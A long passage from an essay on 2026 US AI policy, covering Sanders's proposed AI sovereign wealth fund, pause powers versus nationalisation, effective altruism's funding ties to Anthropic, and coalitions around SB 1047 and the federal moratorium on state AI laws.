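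In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), the senator's office estimates that an annual dividend of 5% could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The sum is right if the valuation is:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

But People's Policy Project, which supports the plan, values the stock at a little over $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, each person would get about $150. The estimates probably differ because they count different companies, or count more or less of a firm like Google as an AI business. AI shares have also risen since June. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so half of that company alone would now be worth $650 billion. Even $1,030 would do little for someone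 who had lost a $60,000 salary.

The fund might also have to choose between paying people and keeping its votes. If the companies paid no dividends, it would have to sell 5% of its shares every year to raise the money. After ten years it would have about 60% of its original shares, and the public's stake in each company would have fallen from 50% to about 30%.

An effective altruist would ask why all the money should stay in America. On Freiman's figures, GiveWell's donors save a life for roughly $10,000. At that price, 1% of Sanders's $350 billion would save 350,000 people a year. The cost per life would rise long before charities had spent $3.5 billion, but even 35,000 lives a year would be a lot for about $10 from each American's cheque.

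A token tax would raise money without giving the state any shares. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on a task that takes an AI agent two million tokens would be $1. If the task would have cost $100 in wages, the employer would still replace the worker. A rate high enough to save the job would also make AI too expensive for many harmless uses. The rate would be the same for a homework helper as for a model that can design a virus, though the tax could slow dangerous research a little if it covered the tokens AI companies use internally. Gage describes the tax as a way for campaigners to get AI companies to negotiate, which may be its best use.

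Unions can bargain over automation only while employers still need their members. A strike that costs a call centre $1 million a day might cost it only $100,000 once AI handles nine calls in ten. So a union should negotiate early and ask for something that will last, such as shares or a legal right to be consulted. A promise of future jobs is worth less, because the union may have no way to enforce it later.

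Most workers can't do much about catastrophic risk through bargaining, but the staff of AI companies could refuse to release a model they thought unsafe. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had enough leverage to get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive. Staff may soon lose that leverage as AI does more of their work. Hashim and colleagues cite a report suggesting that AI has already greatly accelerated Anthropic's own research.

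### A pause button instead of nationalisation

People who call for nationalising AI have different aims. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to take power from a few rich men. He calls for the US government to seize the AI companies without paying their owners, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on the site Schneier on Security, proposes public agencies that would provide AI as a public good if investors gave up on the two companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants America to win the AI race. *Radical Optionality* describes his plan, in which the government would eventually ban private work on the most powerful AI and run an "AGI Manhattan Project" itself.

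Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks nationalising AI would do more harm than good. In *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button* (2026), published by AI Frontiers, he argues that narrower powers can deal with both inequality and catastrophic risk. The government could tax AI companies and have the right to pause AI, while the companies stayed privately owned.

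A regulator doesn't need to run a laboratory to order it to stop training a model, just as a food inspector can close a restaurant without running it. A pause power also avoids much of the legal trouble that Ackerman's plan would cause, since the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Some company heads say they want something similar. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested on 30 November that the government should have authority to block training or releases.

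Socialists have two good answers. One is that a regulator can act only on what it knows. People's Policy Project argues that an owner has finer control and can use it without waiting years for a new law or rule. An owner with seats on the board might hear about a dangerous training run while it was still a proposal, whereas a regulator might hear about it from a whistleblower, or not at all. Inspectors inside the companies, which Amodei has proposed, would reduce this difference.

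Companies will also help to decide when the government may press the button. Ackerman attacks a draft bill that Anthropic has been promoting. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He says this means Anthropic would permit an AI to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a company that kills 40 people can still face lawsuits and prosecution. But the threshold would prevent regulators from pausing a model merely because it was about to put a million people out of work. Arbel would deal with job losses through taxes, which can compensate people afterwards but don't let them refuse the change.

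Nationalisation, on the other hand, makes a coup easier. A government that owned every advanced model would already have the exclusive access that plotters need. Dean Baker, a left-wing economist, asks why any progressive would want to give Donald Trump more power over companies. People's Policy Project replies that Trump has done little with the enterprises the government already owns, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity company. It adds that he shut down Anthropic's best model in June without owning any shares in the company.

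The June shutdown does show that private ownership offers limited protection from a president. The record of public enterprises is less reassuring about AI, because nobody could use a power company or a post office to overthrow a democracy. A publicly owned AI that could replace officials and soldiers would need much stronger safeguards, including several independent bodies that could each refuse to use it.

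### Would a public owner build faster?

The most common objection to Bernie Sanders's fund from people who share his aims is that it would make the government want AI companies to grow. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that the fund's managers would support chip sales as keenly as any private investor, and that the government would be tempted to remove regulations and suppress competition. They cite Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favourable policies to be worth more to them than the stock they give up.

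In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) defends a similar tax on stock and presents the shared interest as an advantage. A company could no longer report profits to its shareholders and then tell the tax authorities it had made none, because the Treasury would be one of the shareholders. This is a good way to prevent tax avoidance, but it relies on the same incentive that worries Nathan Sanders and Schneier.

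People's Policy Project answers that critics contradict each other, since some say a state that owns companies will chase profit and others say it will smother them with rules. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), for example, warns that the bill would destroy American leadership in AI. But these are mostly different critics, and both could be right about different governments. As People's Policy Project says, a lot depends on what the officials in charge want. Trump used the special powers of a "golden share" in U.S. Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open. An owner interested only in returns would be unlikely to do that, but it doesn't suggest that Trump would use such a share to close an AI laboratory.

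The race model's invented companies give a rough test. Racing earned a company an extra $40 billion and added four percentage points to the risk of a disaster that could cost the world $10 trillion. A government that owned half the company would gain $20 billion. If a quarter of the damage fell on its own citizens, their expected losses would rise by $100 billion, so a government that fully counted those losses would still tell the company to slow down. It would let the company race only if it counted less than a fifth of them. Governments may do that, because voters notice a yearly cheque more than a disaster that might never happen.

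Governments have a financial stake in AI even without owning shares in it. The United States already taxes corporate profits at a nominal rate of 21%, and a claim to half of the after-tax profits would raise its share to about 60%. Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer taxing AI to owning shares in it, but a government that relied on a token tax would also want people to use more tokens. The AI Now Institute observes that talk of an arms race already makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic. Public ownership would strengthen governments' existing incentive to favor AI's growth, and more so the more the budget relied on the fund.

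Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather have a public AI model that competes with private ones, like Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built. Apertus is more transparent than the leading American models but much less capable. It is useful to a school that doesn't want to depend on OpenAI, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from building something dangerous. A public model that tried to catch up would be another competitor in the race.

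A government could keep control over AI companies without depending on their profits. It could take the shares as Sanders proposes, gradually exchange them for a broad mix of investments, and keep one golden share in each company that carries the right to veto the training or release of a model. An independent body could hold the veto, with a budget that didn't rise or fall with the price of AI stock. The public would give up some of the gains if AI companies kept growing, and Sanders's cheques would be smaller, but the people deciding whether to stop a dangerous model would have no financial stake in the decision.

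## Money, industry ties and trust

Some of the people who have worked longest on the risks from AI would now lose a lot of money if a government stopped Anthropic from releasing a model. This is the left's main reason for distrusting effective altruists on AI, and it has three premises:

1. Effective altruism depends on fortunes made in technology.
2. Its members helped to found and staff frontier AI companies.
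3. People don't reliably restrain what pays them.

The conclusion is that the public shouldn't rely on effective altruists to restrain those companies. The argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, and it doesn't settle how dangerous AI is.

### One donor and a fraud

Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in late 2025, mostly gives away Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. In Jacobin, Jacob Davis reports that it gave about $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Compact magazine puts the total from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion that year, so one organisation seems to have supplied about two-thirds of the money, which leaves a researcher who falls out with it few other funders to ask.

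Davis argues that AI safety no longer passes the movement's own test of neglectedness, since Anthropic went public at around $1.5 trillion. But that figure measures what investors expect to earn from the company's models, and is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on making them safe. If spending on more capable AI grows faster than spending on safety, safety could become more neglected. Davis is more convincing when he describes the conferences, think tanks and fellowships that the grants pay for, because people whose friendships and salaries depend on a field will find it hard to conclude that it is useless.

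MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (October 2022) traced much of the movement's philanthropy to newly rich people in Silicon Valley. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the richest. He had lunch with Will MacAskill in 2012, and according to Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, MacAskill became his moral adviser. Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and became the best-known example of "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate the pay. FTX collapsed in November 2022 because it had passed its customers' deposits to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

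*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) reports that his charitable fund had already given $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Nothing suggests that the people who received such grants knew about the fraud. But anyone hoping for a grant had little reason to question where the money came from, which is roughly what the left's argument would predict.

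Davis also mentions that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of Alameda, despite an uproar. The hire may look like a network helping its own members, though people on the left usually want employers to hire people with criminal convictions.

### Anthropic's founders and their shares

The movement's money reached AI companies early. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and FTX put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also names Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, among Anthropic's first investors.

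Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of their first hires came from the AI safety community, and many of those were effective altruists.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been close to the movement since 2008, when he got involved with GiveWell. In 2010 he wrote a post for its blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that prevented tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the adults at first because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, says that Amodei later became good friends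 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, and that Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, married Karnofsky. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. That October, the researcher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, 2025).

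Neither of the Amodeis accepts the label "effective altruist". Dario said in 2023 that he wasn't one but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and Daniela said in 2025 that the term was a bit outdated. Shultz doesn't believe them, and Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". With more than 5,000 employees, it probably isn't one any more, but the shares matter more to the left's argument than the label does.

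Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion and has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) reports that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that other staff have pledged shares worth billions. It also cites a former employee whose interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes without knowing whether the job depended on his answer. In August, Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to effective altruism, estimated that listing Anthropic and OpenAI would release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving would take about 120 years to grant that much at its 2025 rate. If a tenth of the money goes to effective altruist organisations, their budgets for the next decade will depend heavily on the price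 of AI shares.

Founders who make these pledges still have a conflict of interest. A pledge weakens the selfish motive for opposing a safety law but adds an unselfish one, which may be harder to notice and easier to defend. Suppose a founder has $20 billion in shares and will give away 80%. A law that halves the share price costs the founder $2 billion and the charities $8 billion. A sincere effective altruist might mind the charities' loss far more, because at $10,000 a life it looks like 800,000 deaths. The price of saving a life would rise with so much money to spend, but the loss would still seem enormous. Stock similarly complains that utilitarians in general can often persuade themselves that what suits them is good for everyone.

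### Two attacks on the same ties

*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the New Republic on 12 October, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves". Linsey McGoey had made a related argument in Jacobin, that effective altruists present billionaires as the solution to global poverty when they are its cause. Part of her essay appears in Bunk's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century*.

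Gyauch-Lewis also accuses this elite of hoarding wealth, which doesn't fit well with pledging to give away 80% of a fortune. But a founder who gives away $16 billion still chooses which problems the money goes to, and voters have no say. As a claim about Silicon Valley's elite in general, the charge is too broad, because many of the richest investors there, including Donald Trump's former AI czar David Sacks, detest effective altruism and justify their wealth without it.

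The other attack, which Williams published in AI Frontiers on the day of Anthropic's listing, comes from within the debate on AI safety. Williams argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies to stop them, and too open to letting AI take over the future, so "humanists" should lead the campaign instead. Gyauch-Lewis's explanation depends on what rich people wanted from the movement, but Williams could be right even if every donor meant well. But the humanists will need funding too, and most of the money for AI safety comes from the donors they would be trying to get away from.

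Some safety researchers are blunter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Transformer quotes a comparison by Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, who said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong.

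Researchers who check AI companies can have social as well as financial ties to them. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, satirises these ties by imagining drone safety researchers who share houses and parties with employees of the drone companies they are supposed to check, and who spend their time worrying about superintelligent dogs. The satire is unfair to concerns about superintelligent AI, but its point about shared houses is a good one. A rule that makes researchers disclose their shareholdings won't reveal that someone's flatmate trained the model they are testing.

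### Is it better to stay or leave?

Anthropic answers that people inside a company can change it, and perhaps its rivals too. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which it would show that careful AI can succeed commercially and other companies would then have to compete on safety.

A race to the top could work for faults that customers notice. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for a cut in the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 1%, because it can't see the difference and most of the benefit goes to strangers. The race to the top needs a regulator to reduce dangers like that.

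There is some evidence that Anthropic will lose business over a principle. It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dates to 27 February 2026. A company that cared only about government contracts would have given in. But many of Anthropic's critics want it to refuse to build the next model, which is harder than refusing a customer.

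People who take safety jobs may also speed up the technology they fear. Davis points out that training models on human feedback and having them reason step by step began partly as safety research, and that both made the models much more capable.

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether that is good advice depends a lot on how staff leave. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers think its next release is reckless. If they resign one at a time, the company can replace each of them with someone less worried, and nobody is left inside to object. If they resign together, it loses a fifth of its researchers in a week. They could also stay and threaten to resign, which might delay the release without anyone losing a job. The worst choice is to stay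 and never threaten anything, because the company then benefits from their work and reputation without giving anything in return. If AI takes over more of the research, a walkout next year may have less effect than one today.

Staff can't be relied on to restrain the companies that pay them, but some have put pressure on their employers. In July about 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, two months before his shares vested, and more than 100 million people read his explanation within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon had feared AI long before he took the job and that a network of effective altruists helped to publicise his exit. If so, the movement helped him attack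 a company that it is accused of protecting, after he had given up a fortune to leave.

### Paying the companies' critics

Effective altruists also reply that their money supports many of the people who criticise AI companies. Wang unintentionally supplied some of the best evidence for this in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later became a director of Longview. The other, Adler, told Nolan how dangerous his colleagues think Anthropic is. Encode's backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away Tallinn's money, so Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is helping to pay for a campaign to slow the company down.

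Wang sees a coordinated plot in this. A simpler explanation is that people in the movement disagree about the companies and often take money from the same few donors. This shared funding is still a problem, because a campaigner who attacks OpenAI may hesitate to criticise a company in which the donor has invested, and outsiders would not know that the campaigner had held back.

Crary (2026) warns that philanthropy can serve as "reputation laundering", as when gas companies advertise their work with conservationists, and that even honest attempts to do good can have this effect. The comparison fits a company's own charitable fund fairly well, but it is a rather poor fit for grants to groups that want to ban the company's main project, since few gas companies fund protests against drilling.

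The American left needs to know whom it can count on when a strong bill comes up. themayadecline (2026) has worked on both sides of the divide, first at GiveDirectly and later running Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* advises AI safety campaigners not to expect help from Anthropic or OpenAI once "substantial checks on their power" are under consideration, because any rule that greatly reduces existential risk will also reduce profits. That seems a sensible default for dealing with companies, but an effective altruist who owns no AI shares could be a good ally.

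### A warning from a shareholder

A conflict of interest should affect how much weight people give a warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. Suppose a new model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. An independent tester approves 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A tester who owns shares in the company also approves 90% of safe models, but 60% of dangerous ones.

| Verdict | Chance that the model is safe | Chance that it is dangerous |
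|---|---|---|
| Independent tester approves | 90% | 10% |
| Shareholder approves | 60% | 40% |
| Independent tester objects | 10% | 90% |
| Shareholder objects | 20% | 80% |

The shareholder's approval is weak evidence that the model is safe, since it raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. But the shareholder's objection is almost as informative as the independent tester's, because objecting goes against the shareholder's interest.

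Anthropic's staff own shares in the company, which is a poor reason to ignore their warning that AI could kill everyone but a good reason to doubt them when they add that Anthropic should be the one to build it. Even the warning can be profitable, though, if it leads to rules that hurt a rival more than they hurt Anthropic. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology accuse safety campaigners of promoting that kind of regulation on Anthropic's behalf, but these groups' backers also have financial interests to protect.

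David Futrelle shows how little the two questions have to do with each other. In September he attacked people on the left who deny the risks from AI, and that same month he attacked effective altruism in The Nation. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than the doom-mongering Trump complains about.

### The charge from the right

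The left sees effective altruists as servants of the AI industry, while Trump's allies see them as a left-wing network that wants to use the state to take over the industry. Sacks accused groups linked to the movement of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The dispute was already under way in November 2025, when Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". When Hegseth acted against Anthropic in February 2026, he accused the company of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

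The campaign grew in mid-September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reports. The following week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). The adviser writes that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and calls the Amodeis' family and professional connections "the Anthropic knot".

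The memo distorts the principle, because giving foreigners equal weight isn't the same as putting them first. It is more accurate about the money, since a donor who wants to save the most lives per dollar will send nearly all of it abroad. The claim that effective altruists are left-wing is also partly right. About 70% say they are left of centre, and Forlini (2026) notes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that some have advocated open borders.

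The movement's call for Congress to require safety tests is no more authoritarian than a call for meat inspections. But a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with inspectors in data centres, would give governments much more power, and people who value liberty are entitled to ask who would control the inspectors. That question is harder to take seriously from an administration that forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June.

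Peter Singer, who helped to start the movement, replied in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He observes that most people who are familiar with the movement's ideas approve of them, whereas Trump's net approval rating is −26 points. People who learn about a movement may be more sympathetic than average, so the comparison slightly favors effective altruism. Still, the attacks don't seem to have made Americans less afraid of AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

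### Elizabeth Warren and the devil

Left and right mostly agree on the facts about the movement, and draw opposite conclusions from them.

| Fact | What critics on the left conclude | What Trump's allies conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists helped to build Anthropic | The industry has bought its critics | Activists have captured an important company |
| A few rich donors fund AI safety groups | Billionaires are choosing how to regulate themselves | Billionaires are paying for rules that will slow America down |
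| The movement counts everyone equally | It ignores who wronged whom | It puts Americans last |

This helps to explain the former Biden official's remark to Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren" while the Washington left thinks they are the devil. The two groups notice different things. Suppose an effective altruist wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, owns Anthropic shares and opposes breaking up the big technology companies. An investor who wants no regulation notices the first opinion and thinks of Warren. Warren's own staff notice the shares and the opposition to a breakup, and see a rich man from the industry telling Congress how to regulate it.

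The way the movement arrived in Washington made this worse. By late 2023, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a "small army" of effective altruists backed by billionaires dominated how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. People who had spent years working on biased algorithms or monopolies had to compete for attention with well-paid newcomers who worried about different risks.

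Some of the hostility to effective altruism among Democrats comes from outside the left. The Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous" had invested in an AI company. A Senate aide who discounts what Anthropic's shareholders say about a bill should discount that donor's opinion about as much.

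## Laws and elections where the two have met

In California in 2024, trade unions and AI safety groups with ties to effective altruism campaigned for the same bill. They got it through the legislature, but a Democratic governor vetoed it. Since then the two sides have helped block federal legislation they both opposed and have spent money in the same elections, often for different reasons.

### California's SB 1047

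Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover models that cost at least $100 million to train and were more powerful than anything then in use. Developers would have had to test such models for dangerous abilities, take precautions against a disaster and be able to shut the models down. According to Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), a company could have been liable if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage and its safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and small companies.

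The bill's three sponsors were already a kind of alliance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund belonged to the AI safety movement, Encode Justice was a network of young campaigners, and Economic Security California Action was a progressive group concerned with economic power. The progressive group liked an early version of the bill that would have stopped cloud companies from charging small customers unfair prices, and pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to most of the computing power that AI companies need.

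Few others on the left joined at first. An early 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters, most of them AI safety groups and small technology companies. Only one was a union, a district council of the Iron Workers. But in late September, the sponsors' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) listed as supporters the service workers' union SEIU, the food and shop workers' union UFCW, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the National Organization for Women.

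The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had the least obvious reason to support SB 1047. It was following 18 other AI bills, mostly about digital copies of performers, deepfakes and copyright. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* reports that SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that didn't directly concern its industry. Jason George, who helped to negotiate the end of the 118-day actors' strike in 2023, said members had seen early how much AI would change and were "the canaries in the coal mine".

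Some of the bill's supporters didn't believe AI would cause human extinction. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but still supported the bill because he thought the industry's billionaires were causing real risks. People can agree that a company should pay for a disaster it causes without agreeing on how one might happen.

*SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, called the size of the coalition "heartening". It suggested that readers share messages from the actors and progressive campaigners who had joined them, as well as from Dan Hendrycks and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

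### The Democrats who asked for a veto

Several California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, using arguments that the left often makes against effective altruists. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, citing testimony to Congress by Emily Bender, the linguist who calls AI a con. They also warned that if the law applied to only a few big companies, those companies might gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect their power.

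Lofgren and Anna Eshoo were among eight House Democrats who had written to the governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 August. Ro Khanna, the most prominent progressive among them, had co-chaired Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign. In a statement reproduced in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, Khanna agreed that AI needed laws but wanted to start with labels on AI-generated material, stronger privacy rules and antitrust. He thought SB 1047 would be ineffective and punish small businesses. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill.

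The complaint about hypothetical risks was weak, because California's legislators passed dozens of other AI bills the same year and didn't have to choose between deepfakes and pandemics. The unions had more reason than anyone to complain if the bill distracted legislators from job losses, yet they supported it. Lofgren's other objections were stronger. The bill relied on standards that nobody had written yet, and a company that might be liable for a stranger's misuse of its model could stop releasing models for anyone to download. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, disputed several of her claims and insisted that innovation and public safety were complementary.

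Wiener also made concessions to the industry. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, he gave up a planned agency at Anthropic's suggestion and limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before its model had hurt anyone. He dropped the threat of perjury charges against developers and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting somebody else's model. Anthropic then said the bill was good on balance. The House Democrats, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it.

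### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, mainly on the grounds that it regulated models by their size rather than their use. He wrote that a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, while the bill would apply strict standards to a large model doing something harmless, so it might give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

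Wiener replied that Newsom was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a bill can cover harmless uses and still miss small, dangerous models. But Newsom could have asked for changes to fix both problems while the legislature was still amending the bill.

Many supporters thought industry pressure was the real reason for the veto. Jacobin blamed a lobbying campaign, and argued that companies objected above all to being liable for the harm their models caused. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 between January and June 2024 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other measures.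 That isn't much for companies of their size, and neither the donations nor the lobbying proves that anyone bought the veto. Newsom said that with bills like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". The same weekend, he vetoed another bill backed by labour, a Teamsters measure that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks.

Newsom's later actions are better evidence of why he vetoed the earlier bill than his donors are. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a new bill by Wiener that the Economic Security Project describes as creating CalCompute and setting transparency standards. SB 53 left out the liability for disasters but still applied to models based on the amount of computation used to train them, which is close to the feature he had objected to. That makes it hard to believe that size was the decisive problem. However, a group of experts he had appointed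 after the veto had reported by then, so he could say he now had the evidence he had asked for.

Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode at 15, told Qureshi in a podcast interview in May 2026 that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. She admitted that many companies were already writing the safety plans that SB 53 requires. She thinks its main value is that a state now has officials who could act quickly if Congress doesn't. She also said that California didn't require outside audits, but that Illinois later did. A socialist could fairly object that companies accepted the law because it changed so little for them. Revanur's argument depends on later laws being stronger, and the audit requirement in Illinois is some evidence that they will be.

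### The 99–1 vote

In 2025 the AI industry's allies tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to broadband funding. A version from late June would have withheld $42 billion from states that kept enforcing their AI laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

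Unions opposed the ban as a threat to workers. In a joint letter, the AFL-CIO (2025) and other unions called the states "our last line of defense" and listed the harms they were trying to prevent, including surveillance at work, firing by algorithm and automated manipulation of wages. In *'Big, beautiful' bill could give a free pass for Big Tech*, Sean O'Brien (2025), the president of the Teamsters, told Fox News's conservative readers that companies already using AI to eliminate jobs had lobbied for the ban.

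AI safety groups wanted to protect laws on the most capable models, like those Wiener and his counterparts in New York were writing. Many people outside the two movements also opposed the ban. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among its opponents. Revanur credits the ban's defeat to conservatives who put family first, mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, singers in Nashville, actors in Hollywood and people in AI safety.

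Side deals can split such a mixed coalition. Cruz offered one to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some child safety laws and a Tennessee law that stops AI from copying singers' voices. The deal might have satisfied parents and musicians, but it offered nothing to call-centre workers. On 30 June the AFL-CIO wrote to senators that the compromise was "dangerously worse" than the original, although the ban would last half as long. The federation asked them to support an amendment by the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey to remove the ban entirely.

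Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell and Markey. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* notes that even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin therefore exaggerates how much the Senate wanted states to regulate AI. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports Cruz's claim that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. That claim was self-serving, but a five-year ban was probably much closer to passing than the vote suggests.

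The industry's allies tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. On 20 November the AFL-CIO opposed them on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, and the attempt failed. President Trump responded in December with an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, as Gage records.

Blocking a law is much easier for this alliance than passing one. A union that wants to regulate algorithmic firing and an effective altruist who wants AI models tested for bioweapons risks can both oppose a ban on state laws without agreeing on what those laws should say. To pass a law, they would have to agree on its text and on what to give up if a senator asked for cuts. The 2025 coalition kept open the possibility of state laws like SB 53 but didn't produce a federal law.

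### Sanders, Yudkowsky and a ban on superintelligence

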